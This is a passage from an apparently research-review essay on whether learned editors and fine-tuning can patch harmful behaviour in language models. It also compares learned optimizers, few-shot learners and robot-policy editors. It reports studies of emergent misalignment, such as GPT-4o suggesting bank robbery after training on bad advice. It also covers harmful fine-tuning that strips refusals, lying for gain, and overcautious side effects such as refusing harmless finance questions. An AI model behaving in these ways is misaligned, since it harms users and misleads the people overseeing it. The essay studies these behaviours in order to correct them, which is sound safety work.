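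The repetition seems to come from the edit. On Mistral, the fluency score fell from 5.34 to 4.65 with the edit alone and rose to 5.89 with the sentence alone. The damage to harmless questions seems to come from the sentence, which on its own cut Mistral's score on trivia questions from 51% to 41%, while the edit alone left it almost unchanged. So the edit does not make the model refuse everything, though it could still block harmless questions that sound closer to a crime. Dong and colleagues found with Qwen2-7B that some benefit for other harms can remain even when repetitive answers count as failures, so general refusal and broken text probably don't explain all the transfer.

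### What the probe measured

The 2.72% fall in toxicity that Wang and colleagues reported for DINM depends on how they measured it. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic online comments from the model's final internal state. The classifier's weights form a direction that represents toxicity. They then measured how closely each column of the edited matrix pointed in that direction and averaged the results.

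This number is weak evidence about removal. The probe was trained on rude comments, and a calm explanation of how to sell a stolen painting may not resemble them. The study also has no control that changes the matrix by the same amount in a random direction, so we don't know whether 2.72% is more than chance would produce.

The other half of the analysis is weaker still. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, DINM did not shift the activity flowing into the toxic region, and Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that it works on the region itself. But the region is a single matrix, and DINM changes nothing else, so the activity reaching it from earlier parts of the network could not have shifted for the same input. A better test would be to fine-tune the edited model on a few harmful answers and see how quickly the harmful behaviour returned.

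### Weights that several harms share

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, ran a more careful test of whether harms have weights in common. They removed individual weights from models such as Llama 3.1 8B and looked at what the models could no longer do. To choose the weights, they took harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of the model and gave each weight the score

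$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

where $L$ is small when the model finds the harmful answer likely. The score estimates what would happen if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −3 scores −0.6, which means that deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. These came to between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

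They then chose weights to delete using one category of harm and tested the model on another, leaving out any request that belonged to both. For example, when testing on privacy, they did not use requests for malware that steals personal data to find the malware weights. Deleting the malware weights still substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, and most other pairs of categories gave similar results. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably with each other but barely overlapped with those for trivia questions.

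Orgad and colleagues also tested models whose ability to refuse they had disabled, which avoids the main problem with DINM's results. Harmful answers still fell sharply, so the effect was not only extra refusal. The pruned models did become more cautious, though, and turned down more harmless questions about personal finance. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to give harmful answers, so pruning had not erased it.

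The result is also a reason not to rely too heavily on evidence from factual edits. Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, but couldn't separate it from the model's other abilities. Harms may therefore share a structure that facts lack. If so, an editor that transfers poorly between collections of facts might transfer better between harms.

But the structure seems to depend on safety training. In checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the ability to give harmful answers became separable from other abilities, beyond the effect of refusal, only after DPO training. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no such separation after Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal. Yet DINM's edits spread further on Mistral than on the safety-trained Llama 2. General refusal therefore probably explains Mistral's scores of over 95% better than a set of shared harm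 weights does, although the comparison is loose because the versions of Mistral were different.

### Repairing a model with one refusal

Fine-tuning a safe model on 100 harmful answers can remove nearly all its refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that training on a single refusal can bring them back. Their usual example paired a question about how to bypass system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. Training on it ten times took a minute or two.

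| Harmful requests answered | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| After one refusal | 0.0% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

The topic of the example made some difference. On a Llama 2 model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests, one refusal about illegal activity lowered the rate to 0.6%, and one about privacy lowered it to 1.2%. Refusals about malware and financial advice lowered it only to 16.4% and 15.2%. Three general refusals lowered it the most, to 0.3% or less. These rates cover all the test requests together, so we can't tell from them whether the malware example failed on some harms or worked slightly less well on all of them.

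Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the result to similar gradients. They compared the gradient from a single general refusal with the average gradient over 256 refusals from 11 categories, using a measure of overlap that is 1 when the main directions coincide. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the model and the example. They also found that a few directions contain most of the gradient, which is less surprising because a short example has few tokens and each token contributes only one outer product.

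So a very small correction can reduce a very wide range of harms. But the three models had all learned to refuse before the harmful fine-tuning, and the repair returned them to about their original level of refusal, or slightly above it. Mistral answered 24% of the requests before the harmful fine-tuning and 16% after the repair. A newly discovered harm is often one that the original safety training missed. In that case there would be no earlier refusal to restore, and this experiment doesn't show that one example about fraud could create one.

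The repaired models did about as well as before on the tests for side effects, which were general ones such as school and university exam questions. As with SafeEdit, these tests don't show whether the models now refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

### Emergent misalignment

Refusals are an easy case because the desired answers are so similar, whereas emergent misalignment has no standard wording. Researchers reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, could start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law and cars in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

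They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, became stronger in every misaligned model they studied. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. They argue that the model had learned such characters from its original training text, and that training it on bad advice about cars, which such a character would give, strengthens the character and makes everything else it would say more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, where strengthening a single feature could make up to 62% of answers misaligned.

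If bad behaviour spreads this way, good behaviour might too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on correct health advice for 35 small steps, after which only 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.1% after the same amount of training on secure code. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this more systematically, with three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Good examples from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that misalignment fell from 28.5% to 2.4% after training on corrected answers to the same prompts used in the harmful training, and to 2.5% after training on good answers to other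 medical prompts.

These corrections reach behaviours absent from the corrective data, as a developer would want from a safety patch. They also use good answers instead of refusals, so they are relevant to behaviours like deception and bad advice. However, there are several reasons for caution.

Some of the apparent spread from correcting one harm to correcting others may be superficial. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to realign it, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared. They studied one model and mostly one dataset, so this doesn't overturn the other results, but it shows how easily a model can respond to the form of a correction rather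 than its content.

The original behaviour may also survive. After training on correct health advice, the OpenAI model still wrote insecure code more often than it did after training on secure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that correct data from another subject mainly stops bad behaviour from spreading and doesn't undo the behaviour that caused the spread. Such data would therefore be little help to a developer who wants to remove the original harm.

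A third reason is that all these models had only recently become misaligned, through short, narrow training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied 12 open models and found that broad misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping training earlier usually avoided it. A harmful habit acquired over months of ordinary training might be much harder to reverse. Researchers also still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open.

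### A shared structure that resists weight edits

Emergent misalignment might seem ideal for model editing, because an editor could find the common structure and change the weights behind it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried something close to this on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf first gave the model identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded the difference in its internal activity. The differences for four unrelated topics lay in much the same small set of directions.

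Blocking those directions in the model's activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same directions in the weight gradient left the rate almost unchanged (26.6% against 26.7%). Three attempts to edit the directions out of the weights after training also failed. After one of these edits, Nadaf measured the structure again and found about 97% of it back inside the space that the edit had cleared.

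Nadaf's failed edits do not show that a learned editor, which also changes weights, would fail. The edits all relied on one way of translating directions in the model's activity into directions in its weights, and Nadaf found that this translation had little to do with how fine-tuning had written the misalignment. Training on good answers also changes only weights, and it does reduce misalignment. MEND has more in common with this training than with Nadaf's edits because it starts from the gradient of a good answer. The failed edits do show that a developer cannot tell which weights to change just by finding a structure that several harms share.

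Orgad and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by deleting a small set of weights before the harmful fine-tuning, and weights chosen using one kind of bad advice often worked for another. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers to harmful requests did not reduce emergent misalignment. Each of these two kinds of misbehaviour seems to have its own common structure, so a patch that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may do nothing about malicious advice in reply to innocent ones.

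### Behaviours that need their own edit

*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that uses neither gradients nor training. The method asks the model each of 25 questions twice, for example once with an instruction to answer falsely and once with an instruction to answer truthfully. Some channels are much more active under the first instruction. The method scores each weight by its size and by how much more active its input channel is under that instruction, then shrinks, deletes or reverses the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix.

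Across five models, the edit raised the rate of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9% on one benchmark when the models were told to lie. A second edit, made using 25 questions about gender, cut the rate of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3% when models were told to be sexist. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built a separate edit for each behaviour, which suggests that one edit will not correct both.

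That is weaker evidence than it seems, because they designed the method that way and did not show that a single edit would fail. In fact, the sexism edit for Llama 3.1 also made the model more honest when ordered to lie, although the edit used no prompts about lying. They conclude that both edits partly weaken the model's tendency to follow such orders. Consistent with this explanation, the honesty edit had the side effect of making four models 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, such as for fiction.

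The more important limit is that the honesty edit had no effect on lies the model told because it had an incentive to. Most people would call both lying when told to and lying for gain dishonesty, but inside the model, lying when told to may have more in common with being sexist when told to than with lying for gain. Developers therefore can't use the names of harms to predict which ones a correction will fix.

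### What this leaves for a learned editor

For refusals, the evidence for shared structure is fairly strong, at least in models with safety training, and that structure should help a learned editor with a held-out category. Zhang, He and colleagues compared only the left-hand side of the gradient $\delta u^\top$, which is the $\delta$ side in the usual layout of a weight matrix. Their high overlaps suggest that refusals for different harms push the model's output in much the same directions. An editor trained on fraud would then already have learned most of what to do with $\delta$ for a request about violence. The overlaps don't measure $u$, so the editor might still misjudge which requests the edit should cover.

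The same structure makes the editor easier to replace, as the one-refusal repairs and DINM's results without the safety sentence suggest. A learned editor could still be more precise. The effects of ordinary fine-tuning spread to other harms and to harmless questions, perhaps because it does not distinguish between them. An editor trained with good locality examples could learn to block other harms without affecting answers to harmless questions. None of these studies used harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones to compare a learned editor with fine-tuning, so this advantage is still hypothetical.

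If a new behaviour, such as lying for gain, has little in common with those already corrected, shared structure won't help either an existing correction or a learned editor. A developer would need a new correction, and a learned editor would have to reshape a kind of gradient that was absent from its training.

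## How learned optimizers and few-shot learners fare on unfamiliar tasks

A learned optimizer is a trained network that replaces a hand-written update rule such as Adam, the usual method for training neural networks. Like MEND, it turns gradients into weight changes, and it has to reshape unfamiliar gradients whenever someone uses it on a new kind of model. Researchers have been testing learned optimizers outside their training tasks for about ten years. They have run similar tests on few-shot learners, which train on many small tasks to pick up a new one from a handful of examples. Neither kind of system edits language models, so the results are evidence by analogy about whether a trained update rule acts something like an ordinary gradient step on an unfamiliar task or does worse.

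### How an optimizer is trained

Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from a model's weights $\phi$ at every step. A learned optimizer subtracts the output of a small network $U$ instead:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - U\big(\nabla \ell(\phi_t), \ldots; \theta\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the optimizer's own weights, and the dots are extra inputs such as running averages of past gradients. Meta-training has two loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains a model on a task for hundreds or thousands of steps. The outer loop measures the result, for example by the model's final loss, and adjusts $\theta$ to improve the next run. Backpropagation through thousands of steps is unstable, so researchers often make small random changes to $\theta$ instead and move it towards the versions that gave lower losses.

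A learned optimizer can fail when a task differs from those in meta-training. The loss may shoot up (divergence), progress may stall in runs longer than those it was trained on, or the optimizer may work on small models but fail on large ones.

Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, showed that an earlier learned optimizer did badly when they changed only the activation function of the small network it was training. They trained their own optimizer on simple mathematical problems, none involving a neural network, yet it trained small image classifiers about as well as Adam did. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, it kept up with other well-tuned optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps. It then stopped making progress, and the loss settled at about 6.5, compared with about 6.9 for random guessing among the 1,000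 categories.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, meta-trained an optimizer on around 6,000 tasks, then varied the width of the target network and other settings beyond the range used in training. In some cases the optimizer still matched Adam with the best learning rate. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, it diverged as the settings moved further from that range. Diverging is worse than taking a small gradient step, which would have lowered the loss a little.

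The largest attempt, *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), used about 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training (a TPU is Google's AI chip). VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in its main benchmark, and more than four times as fast on about half of them, but those tasks resembled the ones in meta-training. VeLO also needs the total number of training steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out, and it failed on models with more than 600 million parameters.

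### A fallback inside the update

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, designed an optimizer called STAR to remain stable even when its learned part is wrong. It adds an ordinary update to the learned one. A model with a single weight $x$ shows why this helps. Let the loss be $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, so that the gradient is $hx$ and the best value of $x$ is zero. Each step subtracts the gradient multiplied by $\alpha + p$, where $\alpha$ is the ordinary step size and $p$ is the learned part. This gives

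$$x_{t+1} = \big(1 - (\alpha + p)h\big)\,x_t ,$$

which shrinks towards zero only if $(\alpha + p)h$ lies between 0 and 2. With $h = 1$, each step multiplies $x$ by the following factors:

| Learned part | No ordinary step | Ordinary step of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (moves uphill) | 1.1, so $x$ grows 117-fold in 50 steps | 0.8, so $x$ shrinks |
| 1.8 (very large steps) | −0.8, so $x$ shrinks | −1.1, so $x$ grows |

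In the first row, the learned part moves the weight the wrong way, as it might on an unfamiliar task, and the ordinary step outweighs it. In the second row, the learned steps are already large, so adding the ordinary step makes them overshoot. Harrison and colleagues prove a version of both limits for models with many weights. They stay below the upper limit by applying strong weight decay to the optimizer, which keeps its learned part small. They also rescale its output, much as Adam does, so that its steps depend less on the curvature of the task. After meta-training on one small network, STAR could train a transformer with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps.

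### Controlling the size of each step

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, February 2026) showed that an optimizer could generalise much further than VeLO with a tiny fraction of VeLO's meta-training. Celo2 was meta-trained for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks, in which small networks classified 8×8-pixel images. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in meta-training, and outperformed both VeLO and a tuned version of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It also trained an image model for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest meta-training run, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On Atari games it matched AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at much lower scores.

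Celo2 owes part of this to a simple normalisation. The optimizer's network proposes a change $\Delta$ for each block of weights, and Celo2 divides that change by its own typical size, the root mean square (RMS) of its entries:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \eta\,\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{RMS}(\Delta)} .$$

The user chooses the step size $\eta$. Suppose the network proposes changes of 0.003 and −0.004 to two weights. Dividing these by their RMS, about 0.0035, gives normalised changes of 0.85 and −1.13. If the gradients in a much larger model led the network to propose 3 and −4 instead, the normalised changes would be the same. The network therefore controls the direction of the update but not its overall size, which is easy to get wrong on an unfamiliar model.

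Moudgil and colleagues tested this on a language model with 30 million parameters. Normalisation lowered the loss from 3.96 to 3.81. Normalising only after meta-training gave 3.99, so the network has to be trained with normalisation to benefit. Moudgil and colleagues also randomly rescaled the weights of the small networks during meta-training, which exposed the optimizer to gradients of many sizes. Leaving this out had a bigger effect than leaving out normalisation, raising the loss to 4.42.

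The learned part of Celo2 may contribute less than its results suggest. The full version borrows a step from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. A weight update is a sum of outer products of different strengths, and Muon makes those strengths roughly equal so that the weaker directions have more effect. In one comparison on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the optimizers differed only in that Celo2 applied this step to the output of its learned network, while Muon applied it to a running average of gradients. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, so by the end meta-training had given almost no advantage over the running average.

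With normalisation, the user must also choose a step size. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven values for each task, and Celo2 did much worse in a later study that used preset values.

### Learning from experts and from old gradients

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ELO, a meta-training method that addresses the problem of long runs. Meta-training usually starts each run from random weights, so the optimizer is trained mostly on the early part of a run. ELO saves the best state from a run and starts 80% of later runs from a saved state. On its own, this made meta-training unstable, so ELO first trains the optimizer to imitate Adam or Muon, then gradually shifts it to lowering the loss by its own updates. Huang and colleagues found that matching the direction of Adam's or Muon's updates mattered more than matching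 their size.

These are the accuracies that two image models reached on ImageNet with each optimizer:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| The same, trained with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, trained with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO raised the simple optimizer's accuracy on the second model from 32% to 75%, even though that optimizer does not normalise its output. Better meta-training can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the optimizer's design. On language models, Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW at every size. It also beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

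*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) restricts the learned part further. Its optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of training. For each small group of weights, a network sets the proportions in which these averages are mixed, and the update is the mixture multiplied by an overall scale. The proportions can't be negative, so the mixture is always a weighted average of past gradients. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 9,000 parameters each.

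Choi and colleagues tested it on 12 unfamiliar tasks involving language, images and graphs. The table gives the average improvement over Adam with its default settings.

| Optimizer | Improvement over default Adam |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | 5.3% |
| VeLO | 4.5% |
| Momentum gradient descent, tuned for each task | 3.7% |
| Adam, tuned for each task | 2.9% |
| Celo2, preset step sizes | −6.0% |

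On the language tasks, Adam updated part of each model in the runs with the new optimizer and in those with Celo2. The study did not include Muon. In its largest test, on a BERT model with 110 million parameters, the new optimizer and Adam both finished with a loss of 7.41. This result is not very informative, because the model had probably learned little under either optimizer. A BERT model with 4 million parameters reached a loss of about 3.5 in the same study.

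On unfamiliar tasks, early learned optimizers could do worse than an ordinary gradient step. Newer ones usually do about as well as a well-tuned standard method or somewhat better, largely because their designers limited what the learned part can do. This also limits how much the learned part can improve results.

### Few-shot learners in distant domains

Few-shot learners are closer to editors in that they have only a few examples to work from. In a typical test, a system has to sort images into five new classes after seeing one or five labelled examples of each. Meta-learners first train on thousands of small tasks like this. The simpler alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on a large set of images and then fine-tune part of it on the new examples.

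*Meta-Learning with Task-Adaptive Loss Function for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) describes a meta-learner as "meta-overfitted" if it depends too much on its training tasks and too little on the new examples. The edit-set view predicts the same fault in learned editors. Few-shot classifiers showed the fault clearly in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019), which trained several meta-learners and a plain classifier on pictures of everyday objects and tested them on bird species. The plain classifier beat every meta-learner. The study's explanation is that the meta-learners had practised only on tasks from one dataset, so they could not adapt to classes that were too different, whereas the plain classifier trained a new final layer on the new examples.

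Guo, Codella and colleagues (2020) tested more distant domains in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*: diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays, in decreasing order of similarity to ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning did better than meta-learning, and accuracy tended to fall as the images became less like photographs. In some cases, the meta-learners did worse than networks with random weights.

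Later researchers recovered some of the lost accuracy by combining meta-learning with fine-tuning. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) included fine-tuning steps in a network's meta-training. This helped slightly in domains close to the training images, but simple fine-tuning was still better in distant ones. Given 50 examples per class, *SB-MTL* (2020) improved on the best earlier accuracy by 13 points on skin lesions and 6 points on chest X-rays, though it still classified only 43% of the X-rays correctly. In *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022), meta-learners trained on deliberately altered image features consistently beat simple fine-tuning. However, the meta-learners were also fine-tuned on the new examples, for the same 50 passes, so they weren't relying on meta-training alone.

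Results are mixed. In *Meta-Album* (2023), fine-tuning beat two of three popular meta-learners. The third generally beat fine-tuning, but lost by a small margin when it had one example per class in an unfamiliar domain, which is the case most like patching a new harm. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025), a study of crop classification from satellite data, describes it as still unclear when meta-learning will beat ordinary transfer.

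### How far the comparison with editors goes

An optimizer usually takes thousands of steps and can correct earlier errors as it goes. After each step, it receives a new gradient from the changed model, and VeLO also receives the current loss. If one step goes too far, the next gradient will usually point back. MEND computes one edit from the gradient of the unedited model and receives no feedback afterwards, so it can't detect or correct an edit that is too weak or points the wrong way.

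Taking only one step also protects an editor from the kind of failure that built up over long runs in early optimizers. In the table for STAR, a 10% error per step became a 117-fold error after 50 steps. Edits can compound like this only when developers apply many of them to the same model. A single edit can still do serious harm, because it has to make the whole correction at once and so must be much larger than a typical training step.

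A more basic difference is the goal. An optimizer has to lower a predefined loss, which is much the same job whether the model classifies tiny images or writes text. An editor has to lower the loss on one corrective example and also work out which other inputs the model should respond to differently. The gradient from a refusal to help sell stolen art shows how to make that refusal more likely, but not whether the model should also refuse to explain how museums recover stolen art.

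Few-shot learners face a version of this problem, since they have to classify images they have not been shown. But they receive examples of every class, which give some idea of where the boundaries lie, while an editor receives an example from only one side of the boundary.

Celo2 and MEND's network also differ in what they can learn. Celo2 applies the same small rule to every weight, using numbers such as the weight's gradient and recent average gradients. It can't learn that a particular direction in a model concerns fraud, so it can't misapply that knowledge to a request about violence. This probably helps explain how it could generalize from 8×8 images to a language model. MEND's network receives whole activation vectors, in which each position has a fixed role in one base model. It can therefore learn which features identify a request, but this also means it can overfit to the harms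 in its edit set.

Successful transfer by learned optimizers is therefore weaker evidence for the transfer view than it first appears. It supports the idea that a network can learn to improve on raw gradients in general, but it is little evidence that a network can learn how broadly a correction to an unfamiliar harm should apply. The few-shot results are better evidence on that question, and they are less encouraging.

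### Which repairs an editor could use

Normalised updates would be fairly easy to add to a learned editor. MEND normalises its inputs but not its output, so an unfamiliar harm could produce an edit that is far too weak or too strong. If the editor divided each edit by its size, a developer could try several step sizes and keep the smallest one that worked. This would restore the injury correction that the toy linear editor had shrunk, as long as the gradient contained no fraud component, which would dominate it.

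However, normalisation corrects only the size of an edit, so if the edit points in the wrong direction, enlarging it makes it worse. Normalisation would also enlarge edits that should be tiny, for example when the model already refuses the request. Normalising Celo2's output only after meta-training did not help, so developers would probably have to retrain their editors with normalisation included.

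MEND already contains part of STAR's fallback. Leave aside the initial rescaling of the inputs, and write the editor's outputs as the original vectors plus learned corrections, $\tilde\delta = \delta + b$ and $\tilde u = u + a$. The edit then has the direction

$$\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^\top = \delta u^\top + \delta a^\top + b u^\top + b a^\top .$$

The first term is the raw gradient. The other three come from meta-training, and nothing keeps them small when the correction is unfamiliar. Strong weight decay on the editor would shrink them, but it would also shrink them for familiar corrections, making those edits somewhat less precise. A better fallback would shrink the learned terms only for gradients unlike those in the edit set, which would require a reliable way to recognise such gradients.

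Even a perfect fallback would protect a model editor less than it protects an optimizer. An optimizer only has to lower the loss, which a small enough gradient step does. An edit has to do more than that, and in Su and colleagues' tests, editing with raw gradients left models worse off than not editing them. A developer could reduce this risk by making one patch with the learned editor and another by fine-tuning, then testing both before deployment.

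The editor could regain some of the missing feedback by making a small edit, computing a new gradient on the edited model, and repeating this until the model gave the wanted refusal. The few-shot results in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* support this approach, since adapting to the new examples mattered more as the domains grew further apart. Some editors already work in several steps, but MEND was trained on gradients from the unedited model, so its later steps would start from a model it had not been trained on.

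Another option is to take ordinary gradient steps first and use a learned network only at the end. *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (Joseph, Thérien and colleagues, 2023) presents an optimizer for models that train on several machines at once. Each machine takes a number of ordinary gradient steps, and the learned network turns the resulting weight changes into one better update. The optimizer transferred to larger image datasets and to language modelling. An editor could reshape the total weight change from a short fine-tuning run in the same way, and that change would contain more information than one gradient. But the extra steps would still come from a single example, so they could increase overfitting.

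Meta-training for editors could borrow ELO's use of an expert. For each example in the edit set, a developer could fine-tune the model slowly and carefully, using many related and unrelated requests, then train the editor to reproduce the result in one step. This would give the editor a more detailed target than MEND's two losses do. But these targets would exist only for harms in the edit set, so the editor would still have to extrapolate to others.

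Choi and colleagues' restriction would be harder to adopt. An editor could compute gradients for several wordings of a correction and choose only how much each counts. That would keep it from producing strange directions on an unfamiliar harm, but it would also prevent much of the reshaping that separates a harmful request from similar harmless ones. Muon's step carries a similar risk, because it would strengthen the weaker directions in an edit, and some of those may come from incidental words in the example.

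Learned optimizers can do well without information about what a gradient represents, but this ability can't transfer to model editors. More steps, better scaling and a safer starting direction can all help an editor produce the requested refusal. But to extend that refusal to the right other requests, the editor needs examples of where refusals should stop, either in its edit set or from the developer who makes the patch.

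## Whether training on a wider range of corrections helps

An obvious way to prepare a learned editor for unfamiliar harms is to put more kinds of correction in its edit set. Adding more examples of familiar kinds is not enough. With over seven times as many examples and a much larger network, PropMEND barely improved on wholly unfamiliar facts. Three systems from 2026 had more varied training, but none of them turns a gradient into a weight change, so they are evidence by analogy. Their developers also held out very different things for testing. A fourth approach has no edit set because it uses a general language model to rewrite another model's weights.

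### One editor for many robot tasks

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, trained an editor for a robot policy, a network that controls a simulated robot arm. The editor changes the policy's actions but not its weights. Every five movements, it receives the camera images, the arm's position and the policy's planned movements, and outputs corrected movements. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the robot completed tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

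The researchers held out 18 of the 130 tasks in the LIBERO benchmark from the editor's training, but the policy had trained on all 130. The policy may therefore already have had some skill at the held-out tasks for the editor to bring out, much as a safety-trained language model can already refuse.

Editors trained on only a few tasks made the policy much worse at other tasks. An editor trained on two tasks completed 93.5% of its attempts at those tasks, but only 1.0% on the held-out tasks, where the policy alone completed 23.3%. With 112 training tasks, the same recipe reached 50.0% on the held-out tasks and the best recipe reached 57.6%. Narrow training also did damage with a different policy and simulator, where an editor trained on four tasks raised success on them from 75% to 84% but lowered it on 12 others from 71% to 25%.

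Longer training doesn't explain the benefit of more tasks. The 112-task editor reached 44% on the held-out tasks after about 51,000 updates, while a 16-task editor trained with the same recipe was at 23% after 100,000. However, results for this recipe varied by as much as 12 points between training runs.

The 23.3% baseline makes the gains look bigger than they are, because the experiment had the policy carry out five movements between observations instead of its usual eight. With eight, the policy completed 41% of attempts at the held-out tasks. The three 112-task editors beat that by 7 to 17 points, compared with 27 to 34 points over the five-movement baseline.

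### Rescued and harmed episodes

To see what an editor changed, Huang, Lin and colleagues paired each edited attempt with an unedited one from the same starting position. An attempt is rescued if only the edited robot succeeds, and harmed if only the unedited robot does. Write $r$ and $h$ for the shares of all attempts that were rescued and harmed, and $k$ for the share in which both robots succeeded. The editor's gain is then

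$$(r + k) - (k + h) = r - h .$$

The table gives these figures on the held-out tasks for editors trained with the same recipe.

| Training tasks | Rescued | Harmed | Success with editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 22.8% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 15.8% | 16.5% | 23.1% |
| 112 | 36.8% | 10.2% | 50.0% |

The 16-task editor fixed about one attempt in six and spoiled about as many, so the overall success rate was about the same as without it. Wider training helped the editor fix more attempts and spoil fewer.

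Editing did the most harm on tasks that the policy could already do fairly well. On the task of putting wine on a cabinet, two of the three 112-task editors cut success from 55% to below 25%. The equivalent for a safety patch would be making the model refuse a harmless request it used to answer. Most requests to a deployed model are harmless, so wrongly refusing even a small share of them matters. Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful, and a patch corrects the model's answers to 40% of the harmful requests but makes it refuse 5% of the harmless ones. The patch would then spoil about 12 answers for every one it corrected.

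Success on the training tasks poorly predicted success on held-out tasks. Among six recipes trained on 16 tasks, one scored 86% on the training tasks and 23% on the held-out ones, while another scored 57% and 39%. A developer who chose between safety editors by their scores on the edits they were trained on could easily pick the one that works less well on other behaviours.

### Why smaller corrections do less harm

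The researchers also tried applying only part of each correction. If $B$ is the policy's planned movement and $A$ is the editor's version, the robot carries out

$$B + \alpha (A - B),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share applied. They compared recipes that limit corrections in different ways. The "bounded" editor, which is the one in the previous table, can make any correction up to a fixed maximum. The "penalised" editor has no such limit but pays a cost in training for moving away from the policy's plan. The figures are for the versions trained on 112 tasks.

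| Share applied | Bounded: success / harmed | Penalised: success / harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49.3% / 11.5% | 57.1% / 7.1% |
| 75% | 56.8% / 7.6% | 60.4% / 5.6% |
| 50% | 58.3% / 5.6% | 61.5% / 4.2% |
| 25% | 56.3% / 5.4% | 51.9% / 4.3% |

Halving the size of the corrections reduced harm and raised success for both editors. A smaller correction leaves more of the policy's plan intact when the plan is already good, and half a correction was probably often enough for a bad plan because the editor could correct again five movements later. At a quarter of full size, the penalised editor's corrections seem to have become too weak.

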